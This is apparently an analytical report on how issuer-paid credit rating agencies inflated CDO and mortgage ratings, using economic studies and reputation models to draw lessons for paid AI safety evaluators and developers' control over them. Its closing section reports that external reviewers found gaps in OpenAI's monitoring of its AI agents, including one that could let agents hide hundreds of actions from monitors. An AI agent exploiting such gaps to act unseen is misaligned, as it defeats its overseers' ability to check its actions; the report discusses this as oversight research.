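If each loan is twice as risky as the analyst thought, the CDO's senior tranche is 16 times as risky. If defaults that the analyst treated as independent always coincide, the tranche is 1,000 times as risky. Real defaults are neither fully independent nor certain to coincide, but a nationwide fall in house prices makes both of the analyst's assumptions wrong at once, because it raises every borrower's chance of default and makes them default together.

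The agencies do seem to have made this kind of mistake. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices, and that it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities before it developed a model specifically for them. Many firms with their own money at stake were just as wrong. By October 2008, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had each written off more than $26 billion on CDOs built from asset-backed securities, and neither would have kept so many if it had known what they were worth.

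If the agencies had faithfully applied models that almost everyone believed, changing who paid them would have made little difference. Economists have therefore checked whether the agencies applied their models faithfully.

### Ratings that went beyond the model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 with the output of the rating agency's own model. The data came from one of the three big agencies, which the paper doesn't name.

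Their 2009 draft explains how the model worked. A AAA security was allowed only a small chance of default, which Fitch, for example, set at 0.08 percent over seven years. The agency simulated defaults in the pool of loans or securities behind a CDO to find the loss that the pool had no more than that chance of exceeding. If that loss was 30 percent of the pool, the other 70 percent could in principle be rated AAA. An analyst could depart from the model's result to account for factors it left out, such as the CDO manager's experience.

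Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation whose results had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's, so the agency's model was fairly conventional. But the share of each CDO that the agency actually rated AAA had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share its model would allow. When the agency departed from its model, it rated a larger share AAA 84 percent of the time, and on average the departures added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

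The weakest deals got the largest additions to their AAA share. In the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, the model supported a AAA rating for 42.6 percent of the deal, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth that did best, the model supported about 85 percent and the agency added almost nothing. Griffin and Tang found that insurance, emergency credit lines, spare collateral and the managers' experience couldn't explain the additions.

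The agency also applied its own standard loosely. Until April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met its limit for AA securities but not for AAA. Griffin and Tang concluded that, with both departures combined, the average AAA tranche had only the protection against losses that the agency's rules required for BBB.

The agency later downgraded the CDOs with the largest additions more severely than the others. If the analysts had good reasons for the additions that don't appear in the data, those CDOs should have done at least as well as the rest, so the downgrades are good evidence that the additions were mistakes. The downgrades don't establish why the analysts made those mistakes, since an analyst who sincerely thought the model was too strict would have left the same record as one who wanted to keep a client.

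### Shopping against catering

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) compared Moody's with S&P in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* to investigate the motive for inflating ratings. If shopping were the only explanation, each agency would have stuck to its standards and issuers would have hidden the ratings they disliked. A CDO that published AAA ratings from both agencies should then have been safer than one that could get only a single AAA.

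Among 2,790 CDOs, they found instead that AAA tranches rated by both agencies went on to lose more than those rated by only one, even though investors had accepted lower interest on the tranches with two ratings. They also found little sign of hidden disagreement. Both agencies had rated 84.7 percent of the AAA-rated CDO capital that either had rated. Where both rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other agreed for 96.3 percent of the capital. Picking the best of several independent scores, as in the earlier calculation, therefore can't have been the main source of inflation in this market.

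Griffin and colleagues then obtained the details of both agencies' models for 716 of these CDOs and found that the agencies had reached the same grade from very different views of the risk. For the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30.3 percent on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57.2 percent. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through a common model, the AAA share differed by 10.5 percent.

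Each agency became more lenient when its competitor was. When Moody's model allowed ten percentage points more of a deal to be rated AAA than S&P's did, S&P went about seven points above its own model. When S&P's assumptions about the underlying loans were ten points more generous, Moody's increased its AAA share by at least 2.7 points, and by as much as 5.8 after the researchers allowed for other differences between deals. An agency is supposed to rate a security independently, so its competitor's leniency shouldn't affect the result. But the banker arranging the deal talked to both agencies and could tell one what the other was prepared to accept.

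During the crisis, a typical increase in S&P's additions (one standard deviation) raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 93 percent. Where S&P had originally judged a CDO's underlying loans to be riskier than Moody's did, it later downgraded the CDO further than Moody's did. The analysts' first opinions seem to have been informative, and the agencies returned to them when they were no longer competing for the deal.

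The evidence for catering is less clear at S&P than at Moody's. S&P also moved towards Moody's when Moody's was stricter. An agency that only wanted to please its clients would have had no reason to do that. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers usually designed their CDOs around Moody's model, so S&P's ratings followed it in both directions. S&P might also have had information outside its model that happened to agree with Moody's. Griffin and colleagues admit they can't rule out every innocent explanation, but catering explains more of the pattern than any single alternative.

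Griffin and colleagues also note that catering depends on the possibility of shopping. An agency gives in to a client because the client could take its business elsewhere, even if it never does. They recommend that agencies publish their main assumptions, their fees and every choice they make outside the model. The same rule for AI evaluators would at least let readers see when an evaluator had changed a threshold after getting its results.

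### Whether big clients got better ratings

If agencies rated generously to keep business, they should have been most generous to the clients with the most business to give. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, tested this on American mortgage securities issued from 2000 to 2006. They could not see everything the agencies knew about the loans, so they looked at how risky investors thought the securities were. If two securities have the same rating but investors demand more interest on one, they presumably consider it riskier.

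During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded more interest on securities from large issuers than on similar securities with the same rating from small issuers. The difference was about 0.15 percentage points, which made the large issuers' premium over safe bonds about 10 percent higher. In calmer years there was no significant difference. By April 2009, prices of securities issued during the boom had fallen about ten percentage points more for large issuers than for small ones.

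Investors may have had other reasons to worry about large issuers. The six biggest in 2006 were Countrywide, General Motors' finance arm, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, and He and colleagues count all six as failures in the crisis. To account for this, they compared each issuer with itself as its market share changed. The difference in interest rates remained, but large issuers no longer got a significantly larger AAA share, and the prices of their AAA securities no longer fell significantly further. He and colleagues argue that this test is too strict because large issuers usually stayed large from one year to the next, so there was little change to measure. That is reasonable, but the study still has better evidence that investors distrusted large issuers' ratings than that the agencies favoured those issuers.

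Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, made a more direct comparison. A bank may be an important client of one agency and a minor client of another. From 1999 to 2011, Bank of America brought S&P 76 percent more business of this kind than it brought Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same amount. If agencies favour their best clients, S&P should have treated Bank of America better than Fitch did, whatever the bank's securities were worth.

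Efing and Hau studied 672 deals, all but 52 of them European, and converted each agency's ratings of a deal into the interest rate that such ratings usually implied. They controlled for missed payments in the underlying pool, for insurance and other protections, and for anything about an issuer that stayed the same over time. A typical increase in the business an issuer shared with an agency was associated with a 41 percent improvement in this converted rating, and the effect appeared at all three agencies. It was larger from 2004 to 2006 and for deals with many tranches, as one would expect if favours are easier to give when a product is complicated and defaults are rare.

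The 41 percent improvement was worth only about 0.04 percentage points, or $400,000 a year on a $1 billion deal, because the average interest rate implied by the ratings was only 0.1 points above that of AAA securities. That is a good reason for an issuer to prefer one agency to another, but it is far too little to make a dangerous security look safe.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in this study. Efing and Hau measured shared business in the six months before and after each deal. An agency might favour an issuer that brings it a lot of work, or an issuer might bring its work to an agency that has always rated its kind of loan generously. In the second case, the agency hasn't changed its standards for anyone. Either way, the issuer's freedom to choose its agency would have produced higher ratings.

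*Large Banks Win Higher Credit Ratings* (Treasury & Risk, 2012) reports on a study that found that agencies rated larger banks more highly and suggested that, at the extreme, some banks might become "too big to downgrade". But the higher ratings may have another explanation, because governments are more likely to rescue a large bank, which makes its debt safer. The evidence from structured securities is more useful because Efing and Hau could compare how different agencies treated the same issuer.

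### Competition from Fitch

Fitch was much smaller than Moody's and S&P until new managers took over in 1989, and its growth gave corporate issuers a third agency to turn to. If issuers' ability to leave weakens ratings, Moody's and S&P should have become more lenient as Fitch took a larger share of the market. Becker and Milbourn found, in a 2011 study that Griffin and colleagues cite, that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch grew, and that those ratings became worse at predicting default.

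But Fitch didn't enter industries at random. It might have won the most business in industries whose companies were changing in ways that also made them harder to rate. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) describes a study of corporate ratings in many countries that supports Becker and Milbourn's finding, because it found that the global agencies gave more inflated ratings after they lost market power.

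The effect of competition on American corporate bond ratings is therefore still unsettled. The evidence is stronger for CDOs, where Griffin and colleagues measured the pressure deal by deal instead of relying on Fitch's share of an industry. They warn that adding more agencies under issuer-pays could make ratings worse. Encouraging new AI evaluators could carry the same risk if developers remain free to choose among them.

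### What people inside the agencies wrote

Internal messages obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations sometimes show what analysts were thinking, whereas statistical studies can show only that ratings followed clients' interests. In May 2004, according to the subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, an S&P employee told colleagues that S&P had just lost a very large deal to Moody's because it had demanded much more protection against losses. The employee wanted S&P to deal with the problem before the next deals came. That August, another S&P message announced a meeting to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals".

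These messages concern the rules for whole classes of securities. Griffin and Tang measured how far an agency went above its model, so their figures would not include inflation caused by changes to the model or its assumptions. If S&P relaxed its criteria to stop losing deals, an analyst could then apply them faithfully and still give an inflated rating.

Former Moody's managers described similar pressure in testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Griffin and colleagues quote. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the team that rated CDOs of asset-backed securities, said he had been able to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt, another former manager, said that bankers were willing to threaten to drop an agency to get their way in a dispute.

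In its lawsuit against S&P, the US Justice Department cited a July 2004 memorandum that gave "Client Value Managers", commercial staff who looked after client relationships, a role in discussions of rating criteria. Efing and Hau quote the passage. The government chose this evidence to support its case, but the memorandum describes an official procedure, so it is harder to dismiss than one employee's complaint.

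The agencies replied that a few messages prove little. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. The SEC had examined more than two million emails, and Griffin and Tang conceded in their 2009 draft that the evidence of misconduct came mainly from a few embarrassing ones. In the most famous, an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." Investigators look for messages like this, and nobody knows how many analysts resisted pressure without writing about it.

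The Subcommittee found that competition for business had affected the ratings, but it also found other causes. The models relied on inadequate data about high-risk mortgages, and the agencies hadn't allowed for fraud, careless lending or a housing bubble. They also had too few staff, despite record revenues. By 2006 both Moody's and S&P had revised their models for mortgage securities, yet they didn't use the new versions to check the securities they had already rated. The flaws in the old models may have been an honest mistake, but that doesn't explain why the agencies didn't recheck the old ratings once they had better models. The cost of the work and the embarrassment of mass downgrades may have mattered as much as pleasing clients.

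### How much the AAA securities lost

All of this assumes that the AAA ratings were badly wrong. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig questioned that in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018). In their data on American mortgage securities without government backing, the AAA-rated ones had lost an average of only 2.3 percent by the end of 2013. The subprime AAA securities had done particularly well, even though the agencies had downgraded more than 90 percent of those from 2006 and 2007 to junk. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the original AAA ratings were only modestly wrong.

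Both sets of figures can be right, because investors can still get back most of what they are owed on a security that has been downgraded to junk. S&P's and Fitch's ratings reflect the chance of default, while Moody's also account for how much an investor will lose.

Even so, 2.3 percent is a large loss for a AAA security. Levin put the historical expected loss on AAA investments at less than 0.05 percent, so these securities lost at least 46 times as much as expected, and more than twice his figure for BBB. One terrible decade isn't a fair test of a long-run average, but Moody's had claimed that a AAA security should survive another Great Depression.

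Ospina and Uhlig also found that a small share of the securities accounted for most of the losses, so some investors lost far more than the 2.3 percent average. After 2008, governments and central banks cut interest rates and supported borrowers and banks, which probably helped homeowners keep paying and so reduced the losses on these securities.

Not every investor could wait until 2013. Suppose a fund bought a AAA security for $100 with $90 of borrowed money. If the price fell to $60 in the panic and the lender demanded repayment, the fund would have had to sell and would still have owed $30, even if the next owner eventually collected $98. For a buyer who relies on borrowed money, an inflated rating can do damage long before the final losses are known.

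These figures leave out CDOs, which did far worse. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) cites an estimate that CDOs lost $420 billion of the $641 billion issued, or about 66 percent. That figure covers all tranches, and the junior ones were meant to take losses first. But more than three-quarters of the average CDO in Griffin and Tang's data was rated AAA, so the junior tranches were much too small to absorb a loss of that size.

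### Private ratings for insurers today

The same pressures may exist in a newer market. Companies increasingly borrow from private funds and insurers instead of selling bonds to the public, and many of these loans have private ratings, which only the borrower and a few investors see. American state regulators use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold, so a higher rating saves the insurer money. The borrower and the insurer may therefore both want a high rating, in which case making the investor pay for it would not remove the conflict.

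The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators work together, compared private ratings of 109 securities with its own staff's assessments. The private ratings were nearly three steps higher on average, about the gap between BBB and A. In 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that smaller agencies competing for this business might be inflating their ratings.

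This is a reason to suspect that the ratings are inflated, but it doesn't yet prove it. The sample was small, and the association's staff could be too strict. Few of these loans have been through a severe recession, so nobody can compare the two sets of ratings with a long record of defaults. Private ratings are also harder to study than the old ones because outsiders can't collect them and count the failures. Many AI evaluations have this problem too, since the developer may be the only one to see the full report.

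### How much payment explains

For ordinary corporate bonds, payment by issuers seems to have raised ratings by a fraction of a category at most, and better information may have made up for it. The evidence that issuer payment inflated the ratings of structured securities is much stronger. Even Lucas, who argues that ending issuer-pays wouldn't improve ratings, accepts there is "ample evidence" of agencies inflating ratings to win business.

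Whether ratings were inflated is a separate question from what caused the collapse. In Griffin and Tang's data, the agency's model would have allowed about 63 percent of the average CDO to be rated AAA, but the agency rated about 75 percent AAA. About a sixth of the AAA-rated securities therefore had that rating only because the agency went beyond its model. If analysts made all these additions to please clients, catering on individual deals explains only that sixth.

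If the pool behind this CDO lost 66 percent of its value, the same proportion as in the estimate of total CDO losses, the tranches below AAA would absorb the first 25 points. The other 41 would fall on the AAA investors, who hold 75 percent of the deal and would lose 55 percent of their money (41 out of 75). If the agency had followed its model exactly, only 63 percent of the deal would have been rated AAA. The lower tranches would then have absorbed 37 points, and the AAA investors would have lost 46 percent (29 out of 63), which would still have been disastrous for a AAA rating.

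This calculation is rough because it combines an average over several kinds of CDO with losses from a market dominated by the worst kind, but its conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. For CDOs, wrong assumptions about house prices and joint defaults did more damage than favours to clients on particular deals. For the AAA tranches of ordinary mortgage securities, the final losses were much smaller, and the differences researchers have traced to client size are also small.

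It is still disputed why the assumptions were so bad. The agencies may have made the same honest mistake as banks, investors and regulators. Or payment by issuers may have affected the models as well as the individual ratings, because an agency that adopted stricter assumptions would have lost deals to its competitors, and one that spent more on research would have earned nothing extra. S&P's messages of 2004 support the second explanation in at least two cases, but they can't show what its models would have looked like if investors had been paying. Banks with billions of their own money at stake also misjudged the housing market, so an independent agency might well have done so too. But it would have had less reason to keep using its old assumptions once it had begun to doubt them.

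## Does the fear of losing a reputation keep paid assessors honest?

Before 2008, rating agencies defended issuer-pays by arguing that they could not afford to lose their reputations. A AAA rating lowers an issuer's interest rate only if investors trust the agency behind it, so if an agency gave good grades to bad bonds, issuers would soon stop paying for its ratings. The agencies repeated this argument when critics accused them of deliberate leniency on subprime securities. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested it with a formal model in *Rating the raters*.

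Whether the answer holds depends on three quantities. A lenient rating earns the agency an extra g. Outsiders will expose the leniency with probability q, and exposure would cost the agency future business worth V. Honesty pays if

q × V > g

Suppose an agency gains $1 million by being lenient (g) and its reputation is worth $20 million (V), which is today's value of a profit of $1 million a year forever at an interest rate of about 5 percent. If the chance that leniency destroys that reputation (q) is 0.02, the agency expects to lose $0.4 million, which is less than it gains, so leniency is more profitable. If q is 0.2, it expects to lose $4 million, so honesty is more profitable. The two are equally profitable when q is 0.05. The same agency, with the same staff and clients, could therefore behave well in one market and badly in another if q differs between them.

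The fear of losing a reputation restrains rating agencies less than it seems to, because they seldom relax their standards for only one deal. A large agency's future business is worth thousands of times any single fee, but an agency that relaxes its standards for a whole class of securities gains on every deal and can lose its reputation only once. The table shows what happens if an agency gives several lenient ratings before anyone finds out, assuming that each has the same independent chance of exposure.

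| Lenient ratings | Total gain | Expected loss if q is 0.02 | Expected loss if q is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $3.7 million | $17.9 million |
| 20 | $20 million | $6.6 million | $19.8 million |

If the agency issues 20 lenient ratings, it is more likely to be exposed, but that no longer deters it because it can't lose more than the $20 million its future is worth. A sudden boom in deals is therefore dangerous even if nothing else changes.

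### Income from complex products

Mathis and colleagues model a single rating agency that cares about its reputation and can choose to lie. They find that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough part of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings.

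A rating agency has more to gain from leniency when complex products bring in more of its income. In an invented example, an agency earns $100 million a year and has a 1 percent chance of being exposed for leniency, which would lose it future business worth $1 billion. The expected cost of leniency is therefore $10 million. Being strict would lose the agency half its income from complex products. If those products bring in a tenth of its income, leniency saves it $5 million, which is less than the expected cost. If they bring in 40 percent, leniency saves it $20 million. Structured securities brought in more than 40 percent of Moody's actual revenue in 2006.

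A better reputation can make an agency less honest. Issuers will pay most for a AAA rating from an agency that investors trust, so a trusted agency has the most to gain from selling one it doesn't believe in. The agency in the model may therefore go through cycles, building up trust with accurate ratings and then using that trust to sell inflated ones.

Mathis and colleagues report that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote. The rise fits their prediction, but it would also have happened if the agencies had sincerely come to believe that house prices wouldn't fall.

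### Booms, trusting investors and competition

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, look more closely at what determines q. In their model an agency gets a private signal that an investment is good or bad, and the signal is sometimes wrong. An agency that sees a bad signal can still report "good" and collect its fee. Investors find out only if the investment defaults, and they then ignore everything the agency publishes. So

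q = chance that the bad signal is right × chance that a bad investment defaults

If the signal is right 80 percent of the time and a quarter of bad investments default, q is 0.2. If rising house prices let nearly everyone refinance, so that only 2.5 percent of bad investments default, q falls to 0.02. With g and V unchanged, the boom alone is enough to make an honest agency lenient.

Booms can also raise g. In the model, trusting investors take ratings at face value, while sophisticated ones understand the agency's incentives and allow for them. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on results might be trusting, and a hedge fund sophisticated. An inflated rating fools only trusting investors, so issuers will pay more for it when more investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues expect trusting investors to be more common in good times, when investors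 have less reason to check.

Their model probably overstates how well reputation keeps agencies honest. It relies on what they admit is a "somewhat extreme" assumption, that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. In October 2008 S&P's president told Congress that the agency's historical data and assumptions had significantly underestimated what happened. An investor who read that testimony could not easily tell whether S&P had believed its own ratings.

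Competition has mixed effects on agencies' incentive to rate honestly. A second good rating adds less to an issuer's sale price than the first, so two competing agencies can't charge as much for inflated ratings as a single agency could. But each also has less future business to lose, and the issuer can buy whichever report it prefers. Bolton and colleagues find that, over a broad range of assumptions, the market as a whole does worse with two agencies than with one.

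*Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010) also predicts worse ratings in booms, but without assuming that anyone lies. In the model, a rating agency decides each year how much to spend on analysts. Weaker analysts cost less and also bring in more fees, because they mistake more bad investments for good ones and issuers pay only for good ratings. But if an investment with a good rating defaults, investors abandon the agency for ever.

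In a boom, a rating agency has four reasons to spend less on accuracy. Fees are higher, fewer investments are bad, fewer of the bad ones default, and good analysts become more expensive. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro cite newspaper reports that banks such as Goldman Sachs offered million-dollar pay packages to agency staff at the height of the mortgage boom. In October 2006 an S&P employee complained in an email of a "severe understaffing situation" that did not show in revenues.

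Their model also shows that V depends on how the agency expects to behave later. In simplified form,

V = yearly profit ÷ (1 − d × (1 − x))

where d is the value today of a dollar next year and x is the yearly chance that the agency loses its reputation. With a profit of $1 million and d at 0.95, V is $20 million if the agency never expects to lose its reputation. If x is 5 percent, V falls to about $10.3 million. An agency that thinks its luck will run out eventually has about half as much to protect, and it takes almost twice the chance of exposure to keep it honest.

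An agency's incentive to protect its reputation also depends on how long it expects the boom to last. If it thinks the high fees will soon end, it has less future income to lose by inflating ratings now. By this logic, the worst ratings should come late in a boom, when insiders have begun to doubt that it will last.

Cole and Cooley have more confidence in reputation. In *Rating Agencies*, they argue that it leads agencies to make sound assessments even when issuers pay, although issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. They worry more about regulators' reliance on ratings. The two views are compatible, because an agency loses little when its bad ratings are exposed if the rules require investors to keep using its ratings.

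### What exposure cost the agencies

The collapse of 2007 and 2008 exposed the rating agencies' errors very publicly, so it shows how much business they lost when their failures became known. Moody's revenue fell by 22 percent in 2008 and was back above its 2007 level by 2011. Much of that fall had little to do with trust, since banks had almost stopped issuing the structured securities that Moody's used to rate.

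In February 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that its decisions about updating its CDO model were based partly on how the updates would affect its business with issuers. This admission strongly supports the suspicion that payment influenced the models as well as individual ratings. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for nearly $864 million.

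These sums are large, but the companies paid them years after earning the profits. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a payment of $864 million due in ten years is worth about $530 million today. Moody's made a profit of $754 million in 2006 alone. Even an executive who had foreseen the exact settlement could have decided that the boom was worth it. The penalties also fell on the companies rather than on the managers who had set the rating criteria. By 2024, Moody's yearly profit had passed $2 billion.

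The agencies kept their customers too. Sibthorpe, in *Finishing What Congress Started*, counts 5,588 investment-grade corporate bonds on the American public market at the end of 2024, leaving out utilities and financial companies. S&P had rated 94.3 percent of them and Moody's 98.6 percent. Sibthorpe works for a competitor, Morningstar DBRS, and wants the rules changed in its favour, but his explanation for these shares is plausible. Many funds are allowed to buy only bonds rated by the big agencies, and some of the bond indices that funds follow accept no other agencies' ratings. S&P owns one family of indices, iBoxx.

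An issuer that distrusted Moody's would therefore have found it hard to leave. In structured securities, where issuers can easily change agencies from one deal to the next, newer agencies have gained ground since the crisis. Sibthorpe considers this healthy competition. It may be a delayed punishment for the big agencies, but the same shift would occur if issuers were shopping for more lenient newcomers.

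Arthur Andersen shows that losing its reputation can destroy an assessor. As Scholl notes, its customers abandoned it after Enron, but federal prosecutors had also indicted the firm, and its clients could move to four other large accounting firms that had not audited Enron. An issuer that left Moody's in 2008 could turn only to S&P and Fitch, which had made the same mistakes. An assessor that fails along with its competitors loses much less than one that fails alone, so assessors have a reason to stay close to one another's standards, as Moody's and S&P did when they rated CDOs.

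### The agencies' next test

In 2026 the agencies had to rate AI companies on whether they could repay their debts, not on whether their models were safe. That September, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were "lobbying" the agencies to give OpenAI and Anthropic investment-grade ratings once the companies went public, according to a *Financial Times* report described in GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. The two banks were advising the companies on going public.

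A good credit rating would be worth a lot to Anthropic. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that the company had arranged to borrow up to $15 billion from banks at an interest rate that depends on its credit rating. The interest rate would be half a percentage point lower with an A than with a BBB-, which would save $75 million a year if Anthropic borrowed the full amount. An investment-grade rating from two of the three big agencies would also release the guarantees behind the loan.

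All three agencies had already given investment-grade ratings to SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, within weeks of its going public in June 2026, even though it was losing money at the time. Its first $25 billion of bonds fell sharply in price as soon as trading began. Investors evidently thought the bonds had been overpriced, but a fall in price is much weaker evidence of a bad rating than a default would be.

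So far there is little sign that the lobbying worked for Anthropic. A senior credit analyst told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still highly speculative and losing money, according to 최's Newspim report, *돈 들어오니 '투자' 등급 달라…앤스로픽·오픈AI 주관사, 신평사 설득전*. By late October none of the big three agencies had published a rating of Anthropic. In November, after the company disclosed spending commitments of about $900 billion, fund managers expected the agencies to rate it one or two steps below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026).

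A smaller agency, KBRA, had already given Anthropic a BB+, the highest junk rating, in June. According to *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, KBRA rated the company without seeing figures for free cash flow and used a "risk score" in place of a full financial model. KBRA gave the junk rating even though it had little information and its client wanted a higher grade.

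The honesty condition can explain this caution. GlobalCapital points out that thousands of commentators have described the risks of lending to AI companies, whereas hardly anyone was warning about mortgages when the agencies rated them. If Anthropic defaulted on investment-grade bonds, people would remember which agencies had rated them, so q is high. But g is also high, because AI companies will probably sell many bonds over the next decade. The fund managers are also only forecasting the rating, and the agencies may decide differently.

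### The condition applied to AI evaluators

An AI evaluator that goes easy on a developer may gain another contract or another chance to study an unreleased model. There are few frontier developers, so an evaluator might have only five equal clients and lose a fifth of its income when one leaves. A rating agency with thousands of issuers would lose very little. Bolton and colleagues predict more leniency towards clients who bring more business, so the small number of developers makes leniency more likely. An evaluator that refuses payment reduces g, but it can still lose access to models.

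The chance of exposure is the most worrying part, because AI has no equivalent of a missed bond payment. Outsiders can expose a lenient AI evaluation only if the danger the evaluator saw and played down is real, it causes an incident that people notice, and someone traces the incident back to the evaluation. If the chances of these are 80 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent, the chance of exposure, q, is 0.02.

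New models also replace old ones quickly. If a hidden weakness has a 2 percent chance of coming to light in any month, it has a 52 percent chance of being discovered in a model used for three years, but only an 11 percent chance in one withdrawn after six months. This comparison overstates the problem for models that anyone can download, which can stay in use for years, and for weaknesses that pass from one model to the next.

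Expert readers can raise q considerably. Few investors could re-rate a CDO, because they lacked the data on the underlying loans. But once a developer releases a model, thousands of researchers can try to make it misbehave and publish what they find. If a danger that the evaluator played down has a 5 percent chance of causing an incident, but researchers have a 50 percent chance of finding it, q rises from 0.02 to 0.2. Reputation should therefore work best for claims that outsiders can test on a public model. It will be a much weaker check on claims about a company's internal security, or about a model that only its own staff use.

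The future income an evaluator would lose with its reputation may be large, since legal requirements for AI audits could bring many years of work. Under Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, an evaluator expecting such growth would probably take more care. But they also predict less accurate ratings in a boom, when skilled analysts are harder to hire and keep. AI evaluators could face the same problem, because AI developers are bidding for the same experts and a fast-growing evaluator may struggle to keep its best people.

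Exposure must also hurt the evaluator. Donors who want to prevent catastrophes would probably stop funding an evaluator that had concealed one. A developer that only needs a certificate might not mind, and might even prefer an evaluator known to be lenient. If developers' fees fund the evaluator, V therefore depends on whether customers, insurers and regulators reject certificates from a discredited evaluator. If evaluators all use similar tests, they may be discredited together, leaving nobody better to hire.

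The condition leaves out staff who care about the result. Many people join AI evaluators because they want to prevent disasters, and would hate to approve a model they thought dangerous even if nobody ever found out. If c is what that would cost them, honesty wins when

q × V + c > g

Suppose an assessor would gain 1 (g) from a dishonest assessment, with a 0.02 chance (q) of being exposed and losing a reputation worth 20 (V). The expected loss is only 0.4, so keeping the assessor honest requires another motive (c) worth more than 0.6. This motive is especially valuable when exposure is unlikely, because it doesn't depend on exposure.

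Rating agencies had conscientious staff too. When Eric Kolchinsky of Moody's refused to rate a CDO, the banker took it to another agency. An AI evaluator's refusal protects the public only if the developer can't easily find another evaluator, or if the evaluator is free to say publicly why it refused. Concern about AI risk could even make evaluators more lenient, if they convince themselves that a mild report now will let them examine a more dangerous model next year.

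Reputation therefore offers the least protection when a paid evaluator reports confidentially on something outsiders can't test, and the most when an evaluator with independent funding publishes its findings about a public model. The size of the difference depends on the values of q, which people can only guess at so far.

A public register could provide better evidence on whether reputation keeps AI evaluators honest. It would record every verdict on the day the evaluator gives it, and later add any serious weakness that others find in the same model. It could show whether evaluators lose contracts, donations or access after others prove them wrong, and whether they lose more after publishing a harsh report. If evaluators lose work for harsh reports but not for being proved wrong, the fear of losing business will push them towards leniency.

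The drawback is that cases would accumulate slowly. With 30 reassuring verdicts a year, a tenth of which turn out to be wrong, it would take ten years to collect 30 wrong verdicts. Back-checks, in which someone independently tests a sample of the same models, would produce evidence sooner and also make wrong verdicts more likely to be exposed.

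## What AI developers control, and how evaluators have behaved so far

Anyone who wants to check a developer's safety claims usually needs the developer's permission. In December 2026, staff from Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, are due to start six weeks of work inside OpenAI. They will take no money for it, but OpenAI must approve each of them, decides which models and records they may see, and can ask for cuts before they publish. Refusing a fee removes only one reason to be lenient with OpenAI, so an evaluator's independence depends on its contract as well as its income.

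### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the organizations that test its models before release. In one excerpt, the evaluator, called the "Supplier", may publish research based on its work if the research is noncommercial, reveals nothing confidential without permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

The contract's definition of confidential information is very broad. It covers any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date, everything the model writes, everything the evaluator discovers by using it, and the terms of the contract itself. If an evaluator found something alarming in an unreleased model and OpenAI refused to let it publish, the evaluator would have no right to reveal the finding, and probably no right to describe the clause that allowed the refusal.

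Another, looser excerpt lifts the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on versions of a model that the public can already use. These terms help academics more than they help anyone deciding whether to trust a new model, since developers often replace a model in less than two years.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it lists several it has approved, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. Evaluators could publish under these terms, but readers couldn't know whether OpenAI had removed anything. A developer's power to block reports can also affect the reports it doesn't block, because evaluators know while writing that the developer will review the draft.

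### The summer pilot

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

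METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this in advance and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. They couldn't reveal what OpenAI redacted, although they had been free to do so in some earlier evaluations. They disclosed these limits and said they expected more openness next time. Readers of the summary still learn that the monitoring had gaps but can't judge how serious they were.

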